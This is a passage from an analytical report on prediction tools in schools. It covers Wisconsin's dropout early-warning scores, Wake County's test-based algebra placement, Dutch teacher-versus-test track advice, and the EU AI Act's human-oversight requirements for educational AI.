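The department called DEWS a "starting point for inquiry" and encouraged schools to combine the score with newer local information. Its guide recommended that schools act immediately on high-risk students and then turn to moderate-risk students. The department also ran training sessions and listed ways to prevent dropout. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did.

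Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, recognised this weakness early. Knowles had developed DEWS, so he had no obvious reason to play down its influence. They cite an unpublished study of middle-school principals, which found that the link between the predictions and help for students was weaker than it could be. In their view, the policy could often reach only as far as a school administrator, and what happened next depended on the school.

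Schools also made their own lists of at-risk students, which did not always match the state's. Feedback suggested that many schools knew about the differences and paid attention to them. Comparing how students on only one of the lists fared could show whether staff or software judged better, but Clune and Knowles don't report those outcomes.

The main users of DEWS were high-school counsellors deciding which new ninth graders to look at first, according to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). Between 2018 and 2021, about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year. Users could download every score in one visit, so the login records show who had access to the scores but not who acted on them. Larger districts logged in somewhat more often. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that small rural districts had less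 use for DEWS because their teachers knew the students personally. They also say that poorer districts used it more, but the correlation they report between use and household income is practically zero (−0.01).

### Good at ranking, bad at percentages

*Of Needles and Haystacks*, Knowles's paper on the system, describes the system's predictions as highly accurate. Perdomo and colleagues tested that claim on about 215,000 students from four successive years of eighth graders, using records that span nearly a decade.

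| Label in eighth grade | Graduated on time |
|---|---|
| Low risk | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 83% |
| High risk | under 70% |

The labels clearly sorted students by risk. In random pairs of one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the on-time graduate had the higher score about 80% of the time. Still, roughly two-thirds of the students labelled high risk graduated on time. By a rough calculation from the table, only about half of the students who did not graduate on time had been labelled high risk, and more than a third had been labelled low risk.

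The scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time, by a wide margin. About 80% of White students with a score of about 35 graduated on time, as did about 80% of non-White students with a score of nearly 60. The department had told schools that a score of 60 meant a 60% chance, so a counsellor who took the scores literally would have been much too pessimistic about both groups.

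Because of the gap between the groups, a school that helped students with the lowest scores first would reach White students before non-White students who were equally likely to miss graduation.

### Did the label help anyone graduate?

The high graduation rate among students labeled high-risk could mean that the predictions were poor, or that the warnings led to help that worked. To separate the two explanations, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of a label's cut-off, using regression discontinuity as in the ST Math study. They included only students within one point of the cut-off, in districts that had logged in.

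| Comparison | Students | Change in on-time graduation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate instead of low | 2,746 | +2.2 (−2.7 to +7.1) |
| High instead of moderate | 1,888 | +4.8 (−2.0 to +11.6) |
| High instead of moderate, within two points | 3,461 | +2.4 (−2.5 to +7.3) |
| High instead of moderate, within half a point | 952 | +5.7 (−4.0 to +15.5) |

A gain of 4.8 points would be worth having, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the estimate halves when the comparison includes students within two points of the cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the label may have helped, but they cannot rule out that it had no effect.

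The method also measures only the effect of the *label*, and only for students near the cut-off. If a counsellor ignored the labels and worked down the list of scores, students scoring 75 and 76 would have got much the same attention. The comparison would then show no effect, even if that attention had helped both students.

A lack of guidance may explain why the effect was small or absent, but better guidance might not have been enough. Clune and Knowles proposed extending DEWS with a national model in which a school team reviews the data, assigns help and monitors the results. *Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of such a system in 73 schools in three Midwestern states. According to Perdomo and colleagues' summary, chronic absence had fallen slightly after a year, but the system had no detectable effect on suspensions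 or low grades. The schools struggled to implement the system, and a year was too short to see whether more students would graduate.

### Knowing the school is nearly enough

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained two new models on the same students. One used all the available data, including each student's attendance and test scores. The other used only facts about the school and district, such as average test results, spending per student and local incomes, so students in the same surroundings got the same prediction.

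They then took the 11% of students with the lowest predictions from each model, to match the share that DEWS labelled high risk. In the group chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen by school and district alone. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters. If help raises any student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, giving it to 4,400 students produces 220 more graduates whichever group gets it.

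This depends on the help working equally well in both groups. Suppose instead that it enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so. In groups of 4,400 students each, about 1,716 in the first and 1,408 in the second would not have graduated on time, so the help would produce about 215 extra graduates in the first group and 176 in the second. Individual data would then be worth having. But the students chosen by school had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. Without knowing which kind of help schools would give, we can't say which assumption is more accurate.

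Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that the school-based approach also overlooks struggling students in successful districts. But it points to help for whole schools, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and the state can identify those schools without scoring every student.

A school-based score is useful to a state deciding where to send money, but not to a counsellor choosing among 300 new students in one school, who would all have the same score. Perdomo and colleagues report that, within the same school environment, the available facts about individual students were only weakly related to graduation. DEWS was therefore probably less informative for the counsellor's decision than its statewide accuracy suggests.

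### Two kinds of false alarm

*False Alarm* (The Markup, 2023), an investigation by an American technology news outlet, drew public attention to racial differences in DEWS's errors by revealing an analysis the department had carried out in 2021. In that analysis, the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. According to the investigation, the department had not told schools about this.

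A system can be equally accurate for two groups and still produce far more false alarms for one of them. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 students.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, did not graduate on time | 180 | 18 |
| Flagged, graduated on time | 80 | 18 |
| Not flagged, did not graduate on time | 20 | 82 |
| Not flagged, graduated on time | 720 | 882 |
| Correct predictions | 90% | 90% |

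The system wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 Group A students who graduated (10%) and 18 of the 900 in Group B (2%). Graduates in Group A were therefore five times as likely to have been flagged as those in Group B. In Group B, most of the system's mistakes were students it failed to flag, since it missed 82 of the 100 who needed help.

But "false alarm rate" can also mean the share of *warnings* that are wrong. By that measure, Group B does worse, at 50% compared with 31% for Group A. The system therefore looks biased against Group A when the rate is calculated among students who graduated, but against Group B when it is calculated among students who were flagged.

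The Wisconsin figures probably describe the share of graduates who had a warning. In Perdomo and colleagues' data, non-White students graduated less often than White students with the same score, so warnings about non-White students should have been wrong less often, not more. If so, at least 42% of the Black students who graduated on time had a warning.

DEWS could therefore be unfair in two ways. If the label brought help, the ranking put White students ahead of non-White students at equal risk. If it lowered expectations, that harm fell much more often on Black students who were going to graduate anyway. Removing race from the model might not have solved the second problem, because the model also used each student's school, and most of Wisconsin's Black students attend schools in the larger urban districts.

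### The state's reply and the end of the system

In its reply, reported by PBS Wisconsin, the department said that DEWS used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present", by directing support to students who might need it. On its website, the department also said that demographic information ensured that each student was compared with the most similar students possible. In these statements the department defended the system's purpose and its use of race but did not explain the gap in false alarms.

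The defence also depends on the support being effective. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told The Markup that under civil-rights law a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout seems to be such an interest, but The Markup pointed out that the argument fails if the system does not work.

On 12 October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed the scores from its website. In a letter to district administrators, the department called this a pause while it looked for data tools that met schools' current needs, and told schools to keep using local data to prevent dropout. The letter did not mention race or the research. In August 2026, the department's page still said it was evaluating the system's future.

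Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This is not evidence that schools are better off without DEWS, because a student who graduated on time that year was in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the system was still running.

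### What a counsellor lost by ignoring it

Suppose a counsellor never opened DEWS but saw in her own records that a boy had missed 25 days of school. She could call his parents, find out why and arrange help. She would have learned from the label that students with similar records, backgrounds and schools often graduated late. That would hardly have changed what she did next, so ignoring the label probably did the boy little harm.

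Ignoring the label could have done more harm to a student who had just arrived from another district and whose earlier absences nobody at the new school knew about. If the estimate of 4.8 points is right, ignoring the label altogether would have kept about one in twenty borderline students from graduating on time. The case for ignoring it is therefore strongest where staff already knew the facts behind the score and had no extra help to offer.

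Following the label could also do harm. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction, however accurate, continues a long history of stigmatising the "dropout". In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend, who had attended schools on Milwaukee's north side, said that such labels could make people "feel less than". She thought the state should use the information to improve schools like hers.

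These are reasons for concern, but they do not show how often the label changed how staff treated students. The label is unlikely to have greatly reduced graduation among borderline students, since the interval extends only two points below zero. The graduation results cannot rule out that some students felt humiliated, or that teachers expected less of them, even though they graduated.

A real-time alert that a student is stuck on an equation, like those in Lumilo, differs from Wisconsin's risk labels because the teacher can check it at the student's desk and act immediately. A wrong alert wastes a minute of her time and does not follow the student into the next school year. A teacher who ignored such alerts because Wisconsin's labels had achieved little could leave a student stuck for the rest of the lesson.

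## Placement by predicted score or by teacher: Wake County and the Netherlands

Wisconsin gave its schools a prediction and let them decide how to use it. In 2010 the Wake County school district in North Carolina made a prediction the default, so students' earlier test scores determined whether the district recommended them for a faster mathematics track. Before that, school staff had largely used their own discretion. In Dutch primary schools, the teacher gives advice first, and a later test can raise it but not lower it.

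### Wake County's 70% line

American students traditionally take Algebra I in ninth grade, but those who take it in eighth grade can reach calculus by the end of high school. In 2009–10, only 30% of Wake County's eighth graders were in Algebra I. *Objective course placement and college readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) reports that among students with similar test scores, low-income, Black and Hispanic students were less likely to be on the accelerated track. This is evidence of unequal treatment, but teachers' beliefs may not explain all of it, because some families press harder for a place than others.

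From 2010–11, the district used a model from the software company SAS Institute to estimate a student's chance of passing the state's Algebra I exam, based on all her earlier state test results. If the estimate was 70% or more, the district recommended her for the accelerated track. A tutoring system's mastery threshold is also a probability, but it concerns a skill the student is practising now, whereas Wake County's estimate concerned an exam that a student entering seventh grade would take two years later.

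The 70% line fell at about the 20th percentile of the district's students, so about four in five were eligible. District leaders did not want to put everybody in Algebra I, because some students were unprepared and middle schools had too few teachers. Brookings' *Does more rigorous middle school math coursework change students' college readiness* notes that algebra-for-all programmes elsewhere had pushed too many students into courses they were not ready for. The rule was still contentious locally. Raleigh Public Record's *Explaining Math Placement* (2012) called the placement policy "long-debated and many-times-revised" when the school board approved it in March 2012.

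Within two years, the share of middle-school students in accelerated mathematics rose from 40% to nearly 70%. Among students with the same academic skill, the income gap in placement shrank to a third of its earlier size, and the racial gap was no longer statistically significant. *Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2015) also reports that placement came to depend less on income and race and more on skill.

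But the district had replaced discretion with a rule and created many more places at the same time. By 2012–13 nearly all eligible students were on the track, which left little room for favouritism among them. Teachers who had been told to fill 70% of places instead of 40% might also have reached many of the students they had overlooked. The studies cannot show how much of the improvement would have come from the extra places alone.

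The rule also did much less to reduce the overall gaps, because many low-income, Black and Hispanic students scored below the cutoff. In the first two year groups, low-income students made up 43% of the grade but only 30% of the students in accelerated classes.

### How often did schools depart from the rule?

In those two year groups, about one in five eligible students did not enter the accelerated track, while about one in twenty ineligible students did. Placements departed from the eligibility rule much more often near the cutoff. 12% of students just below it took the accelerated course, and only about 36% of those just above it did.

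Dougherty and colleagues attribute most of these departures to students and families who opted out. They say evidence from the time suggests that schools caused fewer than 5%. By a rough calculation from the published totals, that would be fewer than 200 of 20,800 students.

But teachers may influence a family's decision. A mother whose daughter scored 71 might well ask the teacher whether the harder course is a good idea, and decline the place if the teacher hesitates. The records would count this as the family's choice, so the 5% figure could understate how much influence teachers kept, especially over students near the cutoff.

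### What happened to students near the line

To find out whether acceleration helped, Dougherty and colleagues compared students just above and just below the line, using regression discontinuity as in the ST Math and Wisconsin studies. Their sample was 3,333 students within 15 points of it, two-thirds of whom came from low-income families. Because many students did not follow the recommendation, the difference in outcomes at the line understates the effect of taking the course. The researchers corrected for this, in essence, by dividing one jump by another:

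effect of acceleration = jump in the outcome at the line ÷ jump in the share accelerated

The second jump is 0.24. If qualifying raised some outcome by 3.3 percentage points, for example, acceleration must have raised it by about 14 points among the students who took the course because they qualified.

About 90% of these students passed seventh-grade Pre-Algebra, but only 11% got an A or a B. One reason may be that many of them joined the track late. The accelerated sixth-grade course covered about half of the ordinary seventh-grade content, and Pre-Algebra continued from there, so a student coming from the ordinary sixth-grade course could have missed half a year's material.

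Each year about a third of the remaining students went back to the ordinary track. The table shows the estimated effect of acceleration on the share of students taking each course by the given grade, in percentage points.

| Course | All | Low-income | Not low-income | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra I, grade 8 | 62 | 50 | 89 | 66 | 60 |
| Geometry, grade 9 | 41 | 34 | 64 | 53 | 32 |
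| Algebra II, grade 10 | 24 | 14 | 52 | 31 | 20 |
| Precalculus, grade 11 | 14 | 5 | 41 | 34 | −6 |

The figures in the last row for low-income students and for boys are too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. The estimate for students from better-off families has a margin of error of 30 points, so the true gap between the income groups could be much smaller than the table shows. Still, the rule gave low-income students a fairer chance of starting the track but not a fair chance of staying on it. The district offered optional tutoring to students who scored between 70 and 80. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that girls and better-off students may have used it more, or that better-off families could help more at home, but they had no good records of who attended.

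Acceleration also had no clear effect on mathematics test scores. With an additional year group included, the estimated effect after one year was +0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.14 to +0.22. The harder course therefore did not greatly lower scores for the average student near the cutoff, although it could have lowered them slightly.

The effects on students' ambitions look larger. Acceleration raised the share of tenth graders who planned to attend a four-year college by 25 percentage points, from a base of 61%, and raised their scores on a college-readiness test by 13 percentiles. Both estimates are imprecise, and the test-score gain falls to about 7 percentiles when the comparison includes students further from the cutoff. The course itself may not have caused these gains, because accelerated students also had classmates who were 0.8 standard deviations stronger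 in mathematics. Their grades in other subjects improved in the first two years, which algebra can hardly explain.

Some of the advantage in courses may also have come from accelerated students taking them earlier. By the end of high school, 38% of students just below the cutoff had taken Precalculus anyway. The estimated effect of acceleration on ever taking it was 10 percentage points, with a margin of error more than twice that size.

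### When a 70% chance turned out to be 40%

About 40% of the newly accelerated students who took the Algebra I exam in eighth grade passed, even though the weakest had presumably already left the track. The model had predicted a 70% chance of passing for students at the placement cutoff.

The district's procedure explains part of this shortfall. A student could qualify with her score from the end of fifth grade or from the end of sixth, whichever was higher. Some students at the cutoff had scored 70 in fifth grade and less in sixth, so the model's latest estimate for them was already below 70%.

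There may be a second reason, but outsiders cannot check it because SAS does not publish the model. Before the rule, somebody who knew the students had chosen most of those who took algebra early. If the model was trained on such students, its predictions would partly reflect strengths that test scores did not measure, such as persistence or a parent who could help with homework. The predictions could then be too high for students placed by predicted score, who might not have those strengths.

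Dougherty and colleagues conclude that rules based on objective measures can identify capable students whom a discretionary system might overlook. The evidence about outcomes supports this only indirectly, because the study's main comparison covers students near the cutoff, around the 20th percentile. When only 40% of students were on the fast track, these students would mostly have been left out whatever their background. Discretion was unfair to students further up, such as a low-income girl at the 65th percentile whose equally able classmate had a place. The main comparison does not measure how she did, though she probably benefited more than students near the cutoff because she was better prepared.

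Dee and Huffaker later listed three evaluations, including the Wake County study, of programmes that use test scores to move students into advanced courses. All three found positive effects on how far students got in education.

### Dutch teachers advise first

Dutch children enter separate secondary-school tracks at about the age of 12. The main tracks, from least to most academically demanding, are prevocational education (*vmbo*, which has several levels), senior general education (*havo*) and pre-university education (*vwo*). A school may also give "double" advice, such as havo/vwo.

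For many years a test score largely determined the track. Since 2014–15, the teacher's advice has come first, and a test has served as a second, objective piece of evidence. The steps are now as follows:

1. The primary school gives each student in the final year preliminary advice.
2. The student takes the *doorstroomtoets*, or transition test, in language and arithmetic in January or February. The result is itself a piece of track advice.
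3. If the test advice is higher, the school must raise its own advice. It may refuse, wholly or in part, if a higher track would not be in the student's interest, but it has to give reasons.
4. If the test advice is lower, the preliminary advice stands.

The third step dates from 2023–24. Until then, a school only had to *reconsider* its advice after a higher test result, and schools raised the advice in fewer than 30% of cases. *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025*, the official annual monitor (Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck, 2026), reports that schools raised it in 76% of cases in the first year of the new rule and in 71% in the second. Teachers knew as much about their students as before, but the new rule changed which decision needed a justification, and that was enough to reverse the outcome for nearly half of the students concerned.

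Most of these changes are small. The share of students with advice for havo or higher rose by only 2.3 percentage points between the preliminary and final advice in 2024–25, because schools mostly raised advice within the prevocational levels.

In 2020 the Dutch government cancelled the test because the pandemic had closed schools, so teachers' preliminary advice became final without any correction. Final advice that year was lower on average, and students started secondary school at slightly lower levels. Both recovered when the test returned.

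### Who is under-advised?

In 2024–25, 28% of students got higher advice from the test than from their teacher. The monitor classifies these students as underestimated. It groups students by socioeconomic status, using a score from the Dutch statistics office for the risk that a child's circumstances will keep her from reaching her potential.

| Students | Test advice above the teacher's | Advice raised, of those |
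|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 71% |
| Low socioeconomic group | 38% | 75% |
| Middle group | 28% | 69% |
| High group | 14% | 80% |
| Girls | 29% | 72% |
| Boys | 26% | 71% |
| Family origin outside Europe | 31% | 81% |
| Schools in the least urban areas | 32% | 63% |

Much of the gap between 38% and 14% comes from the way the system counts, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that teachers expect too little of disadvantaged children. A student whose teacher advised vwo cannot score higher, and many students in the high group have that advice. At the other end, nearly all test advice names two levels, so a student whose teacher advised only one can never match it exactly. If the teacher advises the lowest prevocational level, the test can return that level paired with the one below or the one above. The pairing with the level above counts as underestimation, and 93% of these students received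 it. Disadvantaged children receive such advice from teachers more often.

Comparing students with the same preliminary advice removes most of this problem. The differences between the socioeconomic groups then become much smaller or disappear. Among students with havo/vwo advice, for example, 14% of both the low and the high socioeconomic group reached vwo level on the test. If teachers had demanded more of disadvantaged students before giving them that advice, a larger share of them should have exceeded it.

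The Dutch schools inspectorate found that 11.7% of students in 2020–21 had test advice at least one full level above their school's advice (Inspectie van het Onderwijs, 2022). Around that time, about 37% had test advice that was higher by any amount, so roughly a third of these gaps were at least a full level.

The share of students whose test advice was higher than their teachers' advice has since fallen from 37% to 28%, which the monitor presents as a sign that teachers underestimate students less often. But preliminary advice has hardly changed in those years, while the share of students whose test advice was havo/vwo or vwo fell from 37% to 32%. Lower test scores may therefore explain why fewer students exceed their teachers' advice.

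The evidence that teachers placed girls too low is harder to dismiss. Teachers gave 44% of girls preliminary advice for havo or higher, compared with 48% of boys, although the difference on the test was only two points. An earlier study by the same agency found that test results did not account for the gap and that girls later ended up in the higher tracks more often than their advice indicated. The rule narrowed the gap only slightly, from 3.7 points in the preliminary advice to 3.4 in the final advice.

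Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter to parliament, concludes that children with origins outside Europe are underestimated more often mainly because more of them have a low socioeconomic status. The difference disappears within each socioeconomic group. But the statistics office calculates that status partly from the parents' country of origin and how long the mother has lived in the Netherlands. Comparing children with the same status therefore removes some of the effect of origin along with the effect of poverty, which weakens the ministry's explanation.

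### Whose advice do schools raise?

Among students who score higher than their advice, location matters more than disadvantage in whether the school raises it. Schools in the most urban areas raised the advice in 83% of these cases, compared with 63% in the least urban areas. A rural student in this group was thus about twice as likely as a city student to keep the lower advice.

Rural teachers may have had good reasons, such as a long journey to the nearest vwo school, or they may have valued the academic tracks less. The monitor does not report the reasons schools gave, but it does show that their policies differ. In 2024–25, half of schools raised all or a large majority of eligible advice, while 18% seldom or never did. According to the ministry, about 29 schools each had at least five students who qualified but raised nobody's advice.

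The higher socioeconomic group also had the highest rate at this stage, at 80%. But so many more disadvantaged students qualified that over a quarter of all disadvantaged students ended up with higher advice, compared with about one in nine students in the higher socioeconomic group.

### A rule that leans upwards

Under the Dutch rule, a teacher can recommend a higher track than the test indicates without giving reasons, but must justify holding a student to a lower one. The student gets the higher of the two recommendations unless a school successfully refuses.

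Suppose that teachers and the test each recommend the right track for 60% of students, one track too low for 20% and one too high for 20%, and that their errors are independent. The higher of the two recommendations is too low only if both are too low, which happens in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of cases. It is too high if either is too high, which happens in 1 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 36%.

| Placement | One opinion | The higher of two |
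|---|---|---|
| Too low | 20% | 4% |
| Right | 60% | 60% |
| Too high | 20% | 36% |

In this example the asymmetric rule is no more accurate than the teacher alone. It replaces most of the placements that are too low with ones that are too high, which is an improvement only if being placed too high does less harm than being placed too low.

In Wake County, accelerated placement seems to have done little harm to the average student near the cutoff. Students who found the accelerated course too hard could return to the ordinary one the next year, and their test scores did not clearly suffer. However, they got Cs and Ds, and nobody has reported how they felt about it. Placement in a Dutch track is riskier because the track covers every subject and leaving it can mean repeating a year.

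Dutch evidence on this is not yet available. The monitor reports that 71% to 72% of students are at the level of their final advice in their third year of secondary school. In the low socioeconomic group, 12% are above their advice and 21% are below it or have repeated a year, compared with 7% and 9% in the high group. Even among students with the same kind of double advice, disadvantaged students more often end up on the lower of the two tracks. But the third-year students of 2024–25 left primary school in 2022, before the rule changed. The first students whose advice schools were required to raise will reach their third year in 2026–27.

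Schools choose whose advice to raise, so comparing the students they moved up with those they held back does not show whether the refusals were wise. Because schools differ widely in how often they raise advice, it is better to compare students at different schools who had the same preliminary and test advice. If one school nearly always raises the preliminary advice and the other hardly ever does, these students differ less in what their teachers thought of them than students moved up and held back by the same school.

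### When both opinions are wrong together

The 4% figure holds only if the teacher's mistakes and the test's mistakes are unrelated. A girl who speaks little Dutch at home may do badly on the test for the same reason that her teacher underestimates her, in which case even the higher of the two assessments is low. An asymmetric rule protects a child from one person's low expectations, but it does much less for a child whose scores are low because her earlier schooling was poor.

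Wake County's rule has the same limit. The model started from test scores that already reflected students' income and race, so it could reproduce the effects of both without data on either. Before the rule, a teacher could at least argue that a student with weak scores was ready. Afterwards, about one in twenty students below the cutoff got in. In the Netherlands, 25% of students in the low socioeconomic group receive final advice for havo or higher, compared with 80% in the high group. *Overgang van het primair naar het voortgezet onderwijs* (2026), a further government letter to parliament, says that improving the test is one part of the broader approach needed for a smooth transition to secondary school.

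Letting teachers move students up freely could help children whose scores understate their ability, but teachers may use that freedom most for students they already think well of, or for those whose parents ask. A district that had replaced teacher discretion with a placement rule to prevent such favoritism would be allowing it again for upward moves. The Dutch figures don't suggest that better-off children get most of the generous advice. The ministry says disadvantaged students are over-advised, as well as under-advised, more often than average. A district could guard against favoritism by recording upward moves too, without requiring teachers to justify them.

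### From yearly tracks to weekly pacing

A teacher who unlocks the next unit on Monday can send the student back on Thursday. A student in Wake County usually had to wait until the end of the year to change course, and the advice a Dutch student receives may affect her for much longer. When a decision comes once a year and matters that much, testing every child and requiring written reasons is worth the effort. But if a teacher with thirty students had to write a justification each time she kept someone practising, she would probably let everyone move on to avoid the paperwork.

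The finding that acceleration did no clear harm in Wake County should not reassure a teacher who wants to skip a unit on linear graphs. Wake County's students moved into a complete course with a teacher and stronger classmates, whereas a student who skips a unit may never be taught its content. The evidence about pacing is also less favorable, since the Cognitive Tutor students whom teachers reassigned scored somewhat lower than their classmates.

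Small pacing decisions can still add up. If a teacher keeps a quiet student practising for one extra week in each of ten units, the student loses ten weeks, though nobody decided to put her on a slower track. Software could let teachers hold a student back without comment and prompt them for a reason only when the same student has been held back several times in a row.

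## A legal duty to make override possible: the European Union's AI Act

In Wake County and the Netherlands, placement rules determined who could depart from a recommendation. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also regulates the software. From December 2027, companies must build any educational system that the Act calls "high-risk" so that a person can override it, and schools must appoint someone to do so. "High-risk" here describes the harm a system could do, whereas Wisconsin uses the term to label students.

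### Which systems are high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses in its Annex III. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, reproduces the four that concern education. They are AI systems intended to:

- determine admission to educational institutions, or assign people to them
- evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process"
- assess the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access
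- detect cheating during tests.

The second and third uses matter most for pacing and placement. Whether a system is on the list depends on the purpose its company intends for it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a company cannot take a product off the list by having a teacher confirm each decision.

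On a plain reading of the Act, a tutoring system that advances students automatically is high-risk, because it evaluates what they have learned and uses the result to steer their learning. Viberg, Poquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI*, an editorial in a learning analytics journal, take the Act to classify most AI learning tools as high-risk. The European Commission reads the Act much more narrowly in its draft, where only evaluation that counts towards a final result, such as a grade or qualification, falls under the second use. The draft excludes adaptive systems that adjust difficulty, intelligent tutoring systems and platforms that show teachers students' progress. On that reading, the adaptive practice in Snappet would not be high-risk, and neither would MATHia if European schools used it.

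The draft is not consistent about this, however. It counts automatic "progression to more advanced content" as part of evaluating learning outcomes, and its description of the third use includes finding the right level of "training module" for a student's next step. The list probably covers choosing the next course but not the next exercise, and it is unclear whether it covers unlocking the next unit. The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025), which concentrates on education, had already asked for clearer terms. The Commission may still change the draft, and its guidelines cannot change the Act.

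The Commission leaves tutoring software out because it generally makes no final decision about a student's educational path. This reasoning is weakest when the software holds a student back week after week, because small pacing decisions add up.

One of the draft's high-risk examples is a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports help teachers decide on grades. An AI tutor would therefore be high-risk if its vendor intended its mastery percentages to count towards grades.

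A dashboard that only displays time spent is not on the education list, because it doesn't evaluate what a student has learned or which level suits her. It may not count as AI under the Act, since adding up minutes requires no inference. A dashboard that used AI to infer boredom from students' faces would be illegal, because the Act bans using AI to infer emotions in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

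A tool that recommends a track is clearly high-risk. The draft's example is a placement tool that advises educators whether a student belongs in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class. The European Commission accepts that teachers may override such advice, but argues that a badly designed tool could still misclassify students and harm their long-term prospects.

Wisconsin's dropout score would be harder to classify, because it predicted graduation without assigning anyone to a level, and the draft's education examples do not include dropout prediction. An AI placement test for an evening language course could therefore be high-risk while a label predicting that a 13-year-old will not finish school on time is not.

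### The exemptions and their limit

A company can exempt a listed system if it meets at least one of four conditions. The examples come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Averaging a student's existing grades |
| It improves finished human work | Checking the wording of a teacher's exam |
| It detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing them unless a person properly reviews the case | Flagging unusual grading |
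| It prepares for an assessment | Suggesting questions that a teacher could ask |

The company assesses its own product and must document the result. The Commission considers a specific recommendation about a student to be more than preparation, even if a teacher makes the final decision.

A listed system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance, interests or likely behaviour. A tool that recommends a track from a student's test record does this. A tutor's mastery estimate is almost certainly profiling too, but profiling does not add a system to the list, so the estimate makes no difference if the Commission is right that tutors are not on it.

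### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers five abilities. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
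- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in the system or stop it.

For a placement tool, the first ability might mean knowing that the recommendation rests on a single test, which a student with little Dutch may have misread. Staff would lack the fourth ability if the software enrolled students directly and did not let staff move them.

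The article mentions automation bias, which the grading experiment found for harsh scores. It does not mention confirmation bias, which may have affected the Israeli science teachers. The duty to interpret output correctly may help a little with confirmation bias. But a school could train teachers only to distrust software, which would make them more likely to dismiss good advice.

### What the school must do

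The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide for education technology companies, a school that deploys a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight, make sure the input data is relevant, monitor the system and keep its logs. The people the school assigns to oversight need competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

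State schools, and private schools that provide a public service, will typically also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. A family can get an explanation of an individual decision based on such a system.

Schools already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty covers all AI systems, including tutors that are not high-risk. A 2026 amendment to the Act clarifies that schools need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

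### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for every use listed in Annex III. Education is point 3 of that annex, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes education among the areas the new date covers.

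One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Omnibus mainly changed dates and simplified procedures. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the core requirements did not change.

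Some schools may wait much longer for these protections. If a placement tool is already on the market on 2 December 2027, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include those for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private school could keep using an unchanged tool after that date.

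### Able to override, but not in practice

In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a practitioner complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. Viberg and colleagues summarise four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and others proposed in 2025. The overseer needs the means to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions and the motivation to do the job properly.

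Article 14 deals best with what overseers need to know, but it does not give them time to check the system's advice. A teacher who spends ten minutes checking each of thirty track recommendations needs five hours. If her school gives her only one hour, she can check six properly or glance at all thirty, even though the software has the same override button.

A classroom teacher may not have the authority to override the system. The school decides whom to assign to oversee it, and could choose a deputy head who has never taught the student. The teacher would then have to persuade the deputy head to override a recommendation. Even a teacher with the authority to reject a recommendation may be unable to act on her decision, for example if required software time takes up most of her lessons.

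The right to an explanation helps families somewhat, because a parent who asks why her son is in the lower course may prompt the school to review his placement. But parents who know about the right and feel comfortable challenging a school will probably use it most.

### Nobody has to compare the overrides

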